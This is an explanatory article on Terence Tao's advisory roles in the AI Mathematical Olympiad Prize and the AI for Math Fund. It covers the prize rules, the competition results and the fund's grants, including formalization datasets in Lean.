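# Terence Tao's advisory roles in the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and the AI for Math Fund

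## The Olympiad prize and Tao's appointment, 2023 to early 2024

Terence Tao is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2006 he won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He advises two philanthropic efforts to make artificial intelligence better at mathematics. The older one, the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize), is a $10 million challenge fund for openly shared AI models that can reason mathematically. The AI for Math Fund, which followed in December 2024, makes grants instead of running contests.

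Funding for the AIMO Prize comes from XTX Markets, a London trading firm that uses machine learning to forecast the prices of shares, currencies and other assets. Alex Gerko founded the firm in 2015. It has committed more than £250 million to charity since 2017, much of it for mathematics education, so the prize was closely related to both its business and its charitable giving.

### The Olympiad and its medals

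The prize's target is based on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Countries send teams of up to six. Each contestant works alone on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours a day and no calculator. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. Contestants are expected to write complete proofs, but they can earn partial credit for partial progress. Each team's leaders mark their own students' scripts. Coordinators, whom the host country recruits from around the world, mark the same scripts independently, and the two sides then meet to agree on a score.

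Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a jury of team leaders decides the medals after the marking, so no fixed score earns gold. The jury must award gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, and no more than half of the contestants may get a medal unless two thirds of the jury agree to exceed that limit. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve. In 2023, according to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), 54 of 618 contestants won gold, and the jury awarded five medals more than the limit of one half.

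Tao's own record shows how much the cut-off can matter. In 1987 he scored 40 out of 42, losing two points on the last problem, and the IMO's *Team Score Distribution* for that year has him down for a silver. His gold came in 1988, as the IMO Foundation's *Former Participants* confirms. (XTX Markets put the gold in 1987 when it introduced Tao as an adviser, and the wrong date is easy to pick up from there.)

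### Marking a proof and checking an answer

Much of the prize's design depends on the difference between these two jobs. One of the ten sample problems for the first AIMO competition, which an entrant copied out in ironbar's *Data Understanding*, is to find the sum of the only increasing geometric sequence of five two-digit whole numbers. Trying a ratio of 3/2 soon leads to 16, 24, 36, 54, 81, which add up to 211. To mark the answer, a computer only compares 211 with the stored answer.

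An IMO version would require a proof that no other sequence works. One such proof starts by writing the common ratio as p/q in lowest terms. For all five terms to be whole numbers, the first must be a multiple of q⁴. If the first term is kq⁴, the last is kp⁴. The last term is below 100, so p is at most 3. If q is 1, the last term is at least 16 times the first, which is impossible between 10 and 99. That leaves p = 3 and q = 2, and only k = 1 keeps the last term to two digits. A marker has to read this proof and decide whether a step is missing. The answer-checker does not examine the proof, so a program that stopped at the first sequence it found would get the same credit as one that had ruled out all the others.

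A third option is to check the proof with a proof assistant such as Lean, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Translating ordinary mathematics into that language is called formalization. A proof written in Lean doesn't need a human marker, but someone must first state the problem formally, which can be awkward.

### What XTX Markets offered

XTX Markets (2023) announced the prize on 27 November 2023, with $5 million for a grand prize and up to $5 million more in progress prizes for milestones toward it. It justified using the IMO as the benchmark by arguing that a gold medal predicts later achievement and that half of all Fields Medallists took part in the contest when they were young. This evidence is about people, though, and a machine might win gold by a method that predicts very little about its ability to do research.

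The grand prize goes to the first publicly shared model to perform at a standard equivalent to an IMO gold medal in a competition that the AIMO Prize has approved. A private model that earned gold marks on the real IMO problems would not qualify, nor would a publicly shared model that solved them outside an approved competition. XTX Markets did not specify what score would count as gold, and it left the detailed rules and entry criteria for later. It could not simply use the IMO jury's decision, because the prize runs independently of the IMO.

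In XTX Markets' *About the Prize* the firm proposed that models should receive the problems in the same form as human contestants, and should write solutions that people can read and an expert panel can grade by the usual Olympiad criteria. This was a choice against formal proof as the required format. An earlier project, the IMO Grand Challenge, had gone the other way, and Lean users compared the two on launch day in a forum thread, *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023), by Renshaw, Topaz and colleagues. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, preferred the new approach. Two of the three problems on the first day of the 2023 IMO had asked contestants to determine a set, and Buzzard had never worked out how to formalize a question like that. (The trouble is that a restatement of the question also describes the right set, and a checker needs some rule for refusing it.)

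People in the thread soon raised problems with human marking. A computer can produce a proof far longer than any student could write in four and a half hours. Joseph Myers, who had briefly discussed the prize with XTX Markets some weeks earlier, thought the rules would need a length limit so that nobody had to read a 1,000-page solution. He was less worried about 20 pages of dull algebra, since human contestants occasionally submit that too and the organisers could pay the markers.

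The duty to share drew more argument. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), but its maker may keep the training data and code private. With a fully open model, the data and code are public too. XTX Markets wrote only "publicly-shared" in its launch release. In *About the Prize*, it required winners to have followed a "public sharing protocol" by the time they received the award, which would let a team work in private until then.

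Jason Rute, another participant in the forum thread, thought a technology company might reach IMO gold with proprietary components and get no prize, and that other teams would then spend a year reproducing the result in public. David Renshaw replied that this sounded like a good outcome. Rute also worried that, with this much money at stake, teams might stop publishing partial results for fear of being beaten to the prize. That worry seems to me harder to dismiss. Buzzard answered Rute that labs were already holding results back, based on what current and former DeepMind staff had told him.

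### Tao's statement at the launch

Tao's contribution to the launch was a three-sentence statement in the XTX Markets release. He wrote that using AI to solve, or at least help solve, advanced mathematical problems remained "an incredibly complicated and multifaceted challenge" despite recent advances. He thought it important to experiment with several approaches and benchmark their performance. He wrote that the AIMO Prize promised to supply "at least one such set of benchmarks", which would help people compare problem-solving strategies at a technical level, in a way that the broader public would find accessible and appealing.

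Tao's endorsement was modest, more so than the other statements in the release. XTX Markets suggested that the prize could amount to a new Turing Test, and Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, looked forward to seeing when AI would match the brightest young minds. Tao did not forecast when a model would reach gold or back a particular method. He valued the prize as a means of measurement. On that view, it could serve its purpose even if the grand prize went unclaimed for years, provided that many different methods were tested on the same problems and outsiders could see how each performed.

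### The advisory committee

Tao held no announced post when he made that statement. The committee was still "to be appointed", although XTX Markets already described the former IMO president Geoff Smith as a member. On launch day, Renshaw noticed that the supporters' page of the prize's website carried endorsements from Tao, Buzzard and Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean.

The appointment came in February 2024. In XTX Markets' *AIMO Prize Appoints Advisory Committee Members* the firm named Tao and four others:

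- Timothy Gowers, also a Fields Medallist, who leads a research group on automatic theorem proving
- Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University, who coached the American IMO team for a decade
- Dan Roberts, who works on AI at MIT and the investment firm Sequoia Capital
- Geoff Smith

Five more members joined the advisory committee in April, most of them from machine learning and automated reasoning. XTX Markets' *$10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize appoints further advisory committee members* (2024) named Buzzard, who was about to lead a project to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and de Moura. The others were Lester Mackey of Microsoft Research, Peter J. Liu of Google DeepMind and D. Sculley, chief executive of Kaggle, which hosts the competitions.

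XTX Markets said both times, in the same words, that committee members would support the development of the prize, including by advising on "appropriate protocols and technical aspects" and designing the competitions and prizes. The extent of the committee's authority is less clear. At the launch, XTX Markets had promised that the committee would design the prizes, but Buzzard, who was not yet a member, understood from talking to XTX Markets that the firm itself would decide what counted as partial progress.

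All of these tasks belong to the committee as a whole. XTX Markets assigned none of them to Tao by name and credited no rule or problem to him. Tao's remarks in Opdyke's *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize* repeat his launch statement and add nothing about his aims. He joined before the first competition opened, and at the end of February, according to XTX Markets' *Updates*, the firm still regarded most of its answers to entrants' questions as provisional. He was therefore on the committee while the rules were being developed, but it is unclear from the announcements whether he shaped any of them.

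### The rules of the first competition

The first progress-prize competition (AIMO1) ran on Kaggle from 1 April to 27 June 2024. XTX Markets (2024) set the problems at the level of intermediate high-school contests, below IMO difficulty. The problems were text without diagrams, and every answer was a non-negative whole number. Entrants submitted the remainder after dividing the answer by 1000, so they would enter 12,345 as 345. A random guess had about one chance in a thousand of being correct.

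AIMO1 required only whole-number answers, not written proofs. Smith welcomed the competition as a "serious, objective test for AI", and this format did make marking objective, fast and cheap. But the launch principles had called for written solutions that experts could grade, and Loh had said on joining the committee that the next big breakthrough would come from "solidifying the concept of proof". AIMO1 could reward skill at proofs only indirectly, through correct answers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model had reached gold-medal standard.

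Entrants faced 100 hidden problems, split into two sets of 50. During the contest, Kaggle showed scores on the first set on a public leaderboard. Scores on the second set determined the private leaderboard, which decided the winners. The split guards against a common problem in which a team, deliberately or by accident, keeps adjusting its model to raise its public score and ends up with one that does well on those 50 problems but few others.

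Of the $1.048 million prize pool, $253,952 would go to the top five teams on the private leaderboard, subject to minimum performance criteria. A commenter on the forecasting question *Will the AIMO Prize be claimed before the end of 2024* relayed the split from an earlier announcement, with $131,072 for first place and half as much for each place after that, down to $8,192 for fifth. These amounts add up to the official $253,952. The commenter also said that teams that failed to beat a benchmark score would receive only a quarter of their prize.

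The remaining money, roughly $794,000 or about three quarters of the pool, would go to the first team to score at least 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards. If no team did, it would roll over into the next year's pool. The target was steep for the time. The leading public score was 20 when ironbar wrote up the data in late April.

To collect any prize, a team had to publish its code, methodology, data and model parameters, which is much more than open weights. This rule comes closest to what Tao had hoped for in November. The public can follow the competition on a leaderboard, but researchers can learn almost nothing from a score out of 50 about why one method beat another. They need the code and data, which the rule secured only from teams that accepted prize money.

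## The prize competitions and their results, 2024 to 2026

### AIMO1 and majority voting

Project Numina won the first AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prize among 1,161 teams, with 29 correct answers out of 50. Tao presented the prize at the IMO in Bath on 20 July 2024, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. The larger prize went unclaimed because it required 47 correct answers.

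Numina's language model read a problem, wrote a short Python program to calculate or search, and continued its solution using the program's output. Most of the winning teams worked this way, as Rute (2024) noted in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*. Numina repeated the process 48 times per problem, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), and submitted the most frequent answer. This method, called majority voting, remained the usual one in the later competitions.

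Voting works well when a model's wrong answers differ from run to run. Suppose a model finds the right answer in 40% of its runs and makes a different mistake in each of the others. With enough runs, the right answer will almost always get the most votes. But if 45% of the runs give the same wrong answer, that answer will usually win, and adding runs makes this more certain. Nakago (2026), in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, simulated this second case and found that voting over many runs did worse than a single run.

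A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much shared mistakes cost. If N is the number of runs and r is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of independent votes is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Eight runs count as eight votes when the correlation between them, r, is 0, and as one vote when r is 1. At r = 0.3, they count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6 votes. Numina's 48 runs would count as only about 3.2 votes at that correlation, and adding more runs could never raise the total above 1/r, or about 3.3. To gain more from voting, a team has to make its runs more independent or more accurate.

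In the same month as the ceremony, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had together come within a point of gold on the 2024 IMO problems. Tao did not think this result was directly comparable with Numina's. People had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which then took up to three days. Numina's system ran without human help and, by Tao's estimate, used orders of magnitude fewer resources. It also attempted much easier problems, with numerical answers that a program could often find by brute force.

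### AIMO2

The organisers wanted to make brute force less useful in AIMO2. They raised the difficulty to national Olympiad level and promised "AI hard" problems that would need mathematical reasoning. Answers were still whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Ten sample problems came out in October 2024, and people in Rute's thread soon tested the promise. One problem asks for a three-digit number n that divides two enormous numbers. The first is any other three-digit number written 10²⁰²⁴ times in a row, and the second is the same number written 10²⁰²⁴ + 2 times. Alex Meiburg thought a computer could try every n, but Tao pointed out that the two numbers have about 10²⁰²⁴ digits, far too many to write down. (The answer is 143, the only three-digit divisor of 1001, which is the largest factor that both numbers are sure to share.) Tao agreed with Meiburg about another sample, a puzzle about airline timetables.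 A program could settle it with about seven million calculations, so at least one of the ten was not hard in the way the organisers had intended.

The public scores rose mostly when a large lab released a new model. The top score had stayed at 10 for weeks, then jumped to 18 when Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview came out in late November, and to 20 a day later. In January, DeepSeek-R1 raised it from 25 to 27. The organisers had amended the rules to let them admit new models case by case. Rute wondered whether all the major progress would come from labs' releases, with entrants only making small adjustments to fit them to the contest.

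The winner, a team of seven from NVIDIA called NemoSkills, did more than that. It scored 34 out of 50 on the private leaderboard, in a field of more than 2,200 teams, and gave its $262,144 prize to charity. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, each system had five hours and four L4 graphics processors for its 50 problems. These are modest chips, so the team started from a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B-Base, and trained it on millions of solutions generated by two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The team's work therefore still depended on the releases that Rute had in mind.

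Much of the remaining work went into saving time. The model attempted each problem several times in parallel, using both ordinary reasoning and Python, and the system cancelled the remaining attempts once enough had agreed. In NVIDIA's example, this happened when four of 12 attempts reached the same answer. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision made it 1.5 times as fast, and drafting several words ahead gave a further 1.8-fold speedup.

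NVIDIA took the system's better score on the private set as a sign that it had not merely adapted to the public one. That is reasonable, although small score differences mean little in these contests. One entrant in Rute's thread had seen the same notebook score 10 on one submission and 13 to 15 on others.

The AIMO Prize and OpenAI also tested a closed model, OpenAI's o3-preview, on the 50 problems from AIMO2's public leaderboard. It scored 43, 46 or 47, depending on how much computing power it could use. NemoSkills scored 33 on the same problems and 35 on stronger hardware, so better hardware closed little of the gap, at least for a system designed for weaker chips.

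Nitarach writes that commercial models solved all 50 problems "with sufficient compute", but o3-preview reaches 50 only if its second-ranked answers also count, and Kaggle entrants could submit only one answer per problem. With only its top-ranked answers, o3-preview scored 47, which no open entry had managed. It could not have claimed the prize money for that score because OpenAI had not shared the model.

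### AIMO3

The hardest problems in AIMO3 were at IMO level. Answers could run up to 99,999, which made a lucky guess a hundred times less likely than before. Entrants had one H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a far stronger chip than those in AIMO2, and again had five hours, or six minutes a problem. The prize fund totalled $2.2 million. *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (Deleted User 968128, 2025), a Lean forum post from 1 December 2025, put first prize at about $270,000 and the reward for reaching 47 at $1,589,248. By then, someone had already scored 38 out of 50.

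Nakago, a contestant who works at Sakana AI, says nobody reached 47. The official winner and winning private score are less clear. Nitarach gives 46 as the top leaderboard score but does not present it as final. XTX Markets' news list in late July 2026 included the launch of AIMO3 but no winner.

Nitarach, another entrant, tried to make voting more effective by giving different runs different instructions, such as "work backwards" or "start with small cases", in the hope that they would make different mistakes. The main model was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Nitarach used without further training.

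| Set-up | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, eight runs, standard prompt | 39.3 (average of 21 submissions) |
| Five standard runs, three with other strategies | 40 |
| Two runs with each of four strategies | 38 |
| Eight runs, all starting with small cases | 37 |
| Eight runs, all classifying the problem first | 36 |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight runs | 31.0 (average of three submissions) |
| gpt-oss-20b, 32 runs | 26 |

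Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the score by about eight points, while Nitarach estimates that prompts changed it by two points either way. The claim that the choice of model mattered four times as much comes from these figures, but the ratio is rough. The instruction to classify the problem first lowered the score by 3.3 points, most of the prompt results come from a single submission, and the standard set-up ranged from 34 to 42 without any change. Still, none of the alternatives reliably beat the standard set-up, and quadrupling the smaller model's runs made it worse because each run had less time. The better model's advantage therefore looks real.

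Nitarach's explanation is weaker. It holds that varied prompts had nothing to fix because each run already made enough random choices of its own to keep the runs' errors uncorrelated. All 19 estimates of the correlation r were negative, but the formula behind them always gives a negative value. For a problem that v of N runs got right, it sets the accuracy p at v/N, subtracts p² from the share of pairs in which both runs were right, and divides the result by p(1 − p). The terms in v cancel, which always leaves −1/(N − 1). That is −0.5 for three runs, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for 16, exactly the values that Nitarach reports. The estimates depend only on the number of runs and contain no information about the errors.

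Some evidence points the other way. Nitarach relays an analysis in which the competition's hosts ran gpt-oss-120b repeatedly and counted the problems it answered correctly at least once. The count was about 45.5 of the 50 private problems with 20 runs and about 49 with 100. Nakago says an open model could reach 47 with 20 runs. That is within the hosts' margin of error (43 to 48), but their analysis doesn't establish it.

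Either way, the correct answer was often among the candidates. Nitarach attributes the lost points to more common wrong answers outvoting it, which can happen only if some mistakes recur. The vote needed a better way to choose among them, which is why Nakago calls the problems "easy to guess, hard to verify".

Luck also affected the ranking. By Nitarach's estimate, the standard set-up had a 5.6% chance of scoring 42 or more on any one submission. If the submissions were independent, 42 tries would give about a nine-in-ten chance of reaching that score at least once, even if the system never improved. Nakago saw a large reshuffle when the final results came out and thought the format was part of the reason. Problems arrived one at a time in random order, so a system had to divide its time among them without access to the later ones. Aggressive time limits lowered the average score but gave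 a better chance of an exceptional one, and only exceptional scores won prizes. Nakago suggested showing all the problems at the start.

This seriously limits how well people can use the prize to compare methods, as Tao hoped they would. A gap of one or two points between teams may reflect luck, and a larger gap may mostly reflect which base model they used. People can learn much more from what entrants publish. Sakana AI, for example, released its trained model and data, and Nakago reported that it had been very difficult to improve a model of more than 100 billion parameters with existing public datasets.

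### From answers to proofs

All three competitions checked only final answers. A participant in Rute's thread, RexWang, objected that the real challenge of the IMO is to write a solid proof. He cited an OpenAI solution to a 2024 IMO problem that had the right answer but skipped cases the proof needed.

Buzzard partly agreed. He said he would happily give no points to someone who only stated an answer to a proof question, especially if the answer was a small number. But even finding the answer to an AIMO problem is meant to be hard, so he thought a correct answer was worth something.

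Buzzard's reply is fair, but it works best when a solver can't guess the answer from a pattern, and some solvers certainly try to. Nitarach's "small cases" prompt, for example, told the model to work through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, look for a pattern, make a conjecture and then prove it.

Fields Model Initiative's related *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, which opened in July 2026 and uses top systems from AIMO3, tests whether entrants can detect models that get answers for the wrong reasons. Entrants receive a problem and one of two models, and their method must identify which model it is. The robust model has passed all the organisers' checks, while the other relies on at least one misleading pattern, which the organisers confirmed by testing altered versions of problems. The proposal, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), offers teams up to 10,000 hours on H200 processors and the best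 AIMO systems in a form that any participant can rerun. AIMO has also begun to require training reports from winning teams, which gives researchers more to study than scores.

In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) launched a competition in which experts grade proofs for six IMO-style problems. Entrants may build only on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus model families, which are fully open. This answers RexWang's objection and also addresses a weakness of the earlier contests, where NemoSkills could publish all of its own training data but not Qwen's. With a fully open model, researchers can look for the source of an ability at every stage of training.

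A drawback of the restriction is that it excludes the stronger open-weight models that did well in AIMO2 and AIMO3. The contest's outcome is unclear. The announcement also did not specify whether a gold-standard performance would earn the grand prize.

### Gold at the IMO and the grand prize

Closed models reached gold-medal standard first. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with full written proofs. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had officially entered and that the IMO certified its result. OpenAI tested its model on the problems separately. Neither company had shared its model, so neither result brought the grand prize closer to being won.

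A year later, an open system from NVIDIA scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, where the gold cutoff was 29. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built on Nemotron 3 Ultra. It entered officially, and IMO graders marked all its proofs. It solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two, without which it would have missed gold.

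The system first wrote 384 candidate proofs for a problem, using three versions of the model and eight different prompts. Two of the versions then checked every proof eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks found it complete and correct. If none passed, it revised up to 16 of the best candidates using the criticisms and tried again, for at most eight rounds. Moshkov and colleagues found that adding a second version of the model solved new problems, while doubling one version's attempts added little. This fits the AIMO3 results, where extra votes could not make up for a weaker model.

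Even 16 favourable judgments did not guarantee a correct proof. The system scored itself at about 32, two points too high, because it gave too much credit for the two problems it had failed. A separate panel of models made much the same mistake. These errors are a good reason to keep human experts in a contest with millions of dollars at stake.

The whole Nemotron run used about 4,800 hours of processor time. AIMO3 had allowed five hours on an older chip for eight times as many problems. The Nemotron result therefore does not show that an open model could have earned gold under the earlier competitions' limits.

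Other systems did better on the 2026 problems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that the open model Kimi K3 also got full marks when the paper's open software, which works with several models, put it through repeated rounds of solving and review. By the autumn of 2026, models that anyone could download could perform at gold level.

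There is no public sign that XTX Markets has awarded the $5 million grand prize or changed its terms. The company's news list mentioned neither in late July 2026, after that year's IMO. The AIMO Prize rules still require the winner to reach gold standard in an approved competition and share its model publicly.

NVIDIA seems to have largely met the sharing rule by releasing the two specially trained versions of its model, their training data, the code and the submitted proofs. But its 30 points from the official IMO graders would not be enough for the prize unless the organisers had approved the 2026 IMO as a qualifying competition. Kimi K3's perfect score is further from qualifying because it came from a test outside the official contest.

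## The AI for Math Fund and its grants, December 2024 to 2026

A grant pays for work in advance, whereas a prize rewards work that has already succeeded. Grant funders therefore have to choose between plans and may get nothing for their money, but they can support work without a set goal to compete for, such as a database that other researchers will build on.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that advises donors and runs research funds, launched the AI for Math Fund with XTX Markets on 5 December 2024. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund*, the grants are for work that would benefit the whole field but that no single university group or company has much reason to take on.

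### The launch and Tao's statement

XTX Markets put up $9.2 million. Individual grants could reach $1 million and last up to 24 months, and the launch release, which Markets Media's *XTX Markets is Founding Donor of AI for Math Fund* (2024) reprinted, invited proposals in four categories:

- production-grade software, such as programs that formalize mathematics automatically
- datasets, such as open collections of theorems and proofs
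- field building, such as textbooks and courses
- "breakthrough ideas", meaning research with a high risk and a high possible return

The release gave no example of the last category, but a later grant at the University of Cambridge seems to fit it. Jamie Vicary and Pietro Liò are designing neural networks based on category theory and sheaf theory, two abstract branches of mathematics. They hope these networks will capture the structure of mathematical objects better than current ones do.

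Tom Kalil, Renaissance Philanthropy's chief executive, said the ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians, like the ones programmers already had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024).

Tao wrote in the release that the next generation of AI models and tools had the potential to "enhance collaboration among mathematicians that was previously impossible", and that he was glad to pursue this aim with the two organisations behind the fund. His hope for the AIMO Prize had been about benchmarks. His hope for the fund also differed a little from Kalil's, because an assistant can help one mathematician working alone, whereas Tao was interested in what mathematicians could do together. He did not explain how the tools would make this possible, and none of the four categories was specifically for collaboration.

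In a blog post of the same day, *AI for Math fund*, Tao described the program as focusing on automated theorem proving, called the $9.2 million "initial" funding, and went through the categories with examples of projects. On social media, he wrote that he had agreed to serve on the advisory board and that the fund was "entirely supported by private donations".

### The advisers and the choice of projects

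Sarah Constantin (2024) advertised the fund to a mailing list of type theorists in *AI for Math Fund announcement*, which lists seven advisers. Besides Tao, they were Anima Anandkumar, Jia Deng, Simon Frieder, Mike Frumkin, Albert Q. Jiang and Sean Welleck, most of whom work on machine learning. Only Tao was also on the advisory committee that XTX Markets announced for the AIMO Prize in 2024.

The first round had two stages, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call* (2024). Applicants had until 10 January 2025 to submit a web form, which was expected to take less than an hour to fill in. Those the fund invited to continue had until 3 March to send a full proposal. Successful applicants would typically have a track record in formal verification, proof assistants, dependent type theory (the kind of logic Lean is built on) or machine learning. All funded work had to be publicly available.

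Renaissance Philanthropy does not appear to have published the fund's criteria for scoring proposals, the names of its reviewers or a policy on conflicts of interest. It is also unclear whether the advisers ranked applications, commented on a few, or only helped to design the program.

These gaps matter because the field is small. One grant went to Raghu Meka, a computer scientist at UCLA, Tao's own university. Another went to Kevin Buzzard, who sits on the AIMO Prize's advisory committee. Imperial College London's *£5 million grant to establish new laboratory for AI-assisted mathematics at Imperial* (2026) later announced a further, direct gift from XTX Markets for a laboratory that Buzzard will lead. None of this is evidence of favouritism, and both are strong candidates on any reasonable criteria. But outsiders cannot tell whether Tao read the UCLA application or recused himself.

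### The money

The fund received 280 applications and made 29 grants, which Renaissance Philanthropy announced on 17 September 2025. By then XTX Markets had doubled its contribution to $18 million, an increase Tao attributed to the number of high-quality submissions. The average grant was about $620,000, though some were shared among several teams. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* describes a grant of roughly $1 million, shared with groups in Copenhagen and London, for tools in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

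Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced a further $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. The announcement is dated 5 March 2025, but the year is a misprint, since the text discusses the 2025 winners and sets an application deadline of 30 March 2026. Of the new money, $10.5 million was for a second round of grants of between $100,000 and $1 million each. At the first round's average grant, that would pay for about 17 projects.

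The remaining $3 million was for micro-grants and other field-building work. Renaissance Philanthropy now offers seed grants of up to $100,000 on a rolling basis for work such as early prototypes and workshops. It also planned to place students in the first-round teams for ten weeks in summer 2026, with stipends of $20,000 to $30,000. ILLC's *AI for Math Fund Summer Fellowship [Europe and remote]* lists seven places.

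Decisions on the second round were due in August 2026. No list of winners seems to be public yet, so the first 29 grants are the only evidence of what the funding has produced.

### Buzzard's dataset of theorem statements

The clearest result so far comes from Buzzard's project at Imperial College London. Jasutan's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* described a two-year plan in which four researchers would write the statements of hundreds of recent theorems in Lean, without the proofs. AI systems could then try to supply the proofs, and Lean would check them.

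Stating a theorem in Lean requires an exact definition of every object in the statement, and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks many of the definitions that researchers use. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) went through 207 papers published since 2020 in the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. They rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean, from level 1, where Mathlib already had everything necessary, to level 5, where writing the definitions would be a major research project.

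| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Stated in Lean | Proved in Lean by 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

The team finished 50 statements in ten months, starting with the easiest, and released them as AnnalsChallenge. The collection is therefore far from a representative sample of the journal. It covers 8 of the 13 combinatorics papers but none of the 16 on Lie groups and related subjects.

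Several of the theorems about finite groups can be stated in elementary language, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups. Nobody had formalized the classification, whose proof runs to more than ten thousand pages.

Getting the statements right was hard, even for an experienced team. Lean can check that a statement is well-formed, but not that it means the same as the one in the paper. Mathematicians reviewed all 50 by hand. The team then used two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to search for errors, and the models found mistakes in the team's own work on 11 papers. For another seven, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems says that a positive number is at most a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ is 1 because log 1 is 0.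 Requiring ℓ to be at least 2 fixes the theorem.

The audit was worthwhile because it found errors in more than a fifth of statements that experts had already reviewed. Larger collections may have similar errors, since nobody can check each of their statements this carefully.

AnnalsChallenge went live on LeanEval, a public leaderboard for AI-written Lean proofs, on 17 August 2026. Within seven weeks, entrants had proved 40 of the 50 theorems. Axiom Math's system proved all 40. Browning and colleagues caution that the ranking is a poor comparison of methods because entrants had different amounts of computing power, human help and access to the original papers. Still, the results show how quickly the field moved. When Imperial announced the grant, Jasutan wrote that existing tools were limited to school-level mathematics.

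AnnalsChallenge may not last long as a test of AI provers, but its other purpose, enlarging Mathlib, seems to me more durable. The team needed new definitions and contributed most of them to the library, where anyone can use them. The other 157 papers will need many more definitions. In areas such as symplectic geometry and the theory of automorphic representations, Lean users often cannot even state the theorems yet.

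### Proof search and links to other software

Meka's project, with Pravesh Kothari of Princeton, is about finding proofs. UCLA describes two test cases. The first is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A method called resolution can prove that no choice works. It takes two clauses that disagree about one variable and merges what is left. Suppose a formula requires all of the following:

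1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x

One of the first two clauses contains y and the other contains "not y", so merging them leaves x. This contradicts the third clause, which completes the proof. A computer can check each step instantly, but choosing which clauses to merge is hard because a large formula allows an enormous number of choices and most don't lead to a proof.

The second test case is Sidorenko's conjecture, a major open problem in combinatorics at the time of the award. It concerns bipartite patterns, whose points fall into two groups with edges only between the groups. Roughly, the conjecture is that among networks with a given density of edges, random ones contain the fewest copies of any such pattern. If the edge density is p and the pattern has e edges, the density of copies should be at least pᵉ. For a square, the bound is p⁴, which mathematicians can prove by applying the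 Cauchy–Schwarz inequality twice. Other patterns may need much longer chains of inequalities. Meka and Kothari want to apply machine learning to the problem, though UCLA's account covers only their plans.

Two other grants connect Lean to software that mathematicians already use. David Roe and Andrew Sutherland of MIT and Chris Birkbeck of the University of East Anglia are linking it to the L-functions and Modular Forms Database (LMFDB), an online encyclopedia of number theory. According to MIT News' *MIT affiliates win AI for Math grants to accelerate mathematical discovery*, Mathlib holds about 10⁵ results and the LMFDB more than 10⁹ statements. Formalizing proofs of all the LMFDB's statements would be hopeless, so the team plans to make them available in Lean as assertions that nobody has formally proved yet. A person or an AI system could then search the whole database for useful facts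 and formalize only the few that a proof needs.

Sutherland's example is from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One step relies on a particular curve having only finitely many rational points, none of them of a certain type. Software can verify this easily, but proving it by hand isn't realistic and formalizing it may be awkward. With the link in place, a Lean user could assume the fact and continue the proof. The finished proof would then depend on the database being right until someone formally proves the fact.

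Sometimes the outside program can supply something that Lean can check for itself. Anton Leykin's team, according to Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant*, is building a two-way link between Lean and Macaulay2, a program for computational algebra. Suppose that x + y = 3 and xy = 2, and the task is to prove that x² + y² = 5. Macaulay2 can look for multipliers that build the conclusion out of the assumptions:

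x² + y² − 5 = (x + y + 3)(x + y − 3) − 2(xy − 2)

Both terms on the right are zero, so the left side is zero. Lean only has to multiply out the brackets to confirm the identity, so Macaulay2 does not need to be free of bugs.

A group at Carnegie Mellon that includes Welleck, one of the fund's advisers, has already built a small link of this kind. The group wrote it in 315 lines of code, using a general translator between Lean and other programs' languages (Rowney, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026, *DSLean*). They do not present the link as part of Leykin's project, but it suggests that the basic idea is sound.

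### Morrison's plea for usable tools

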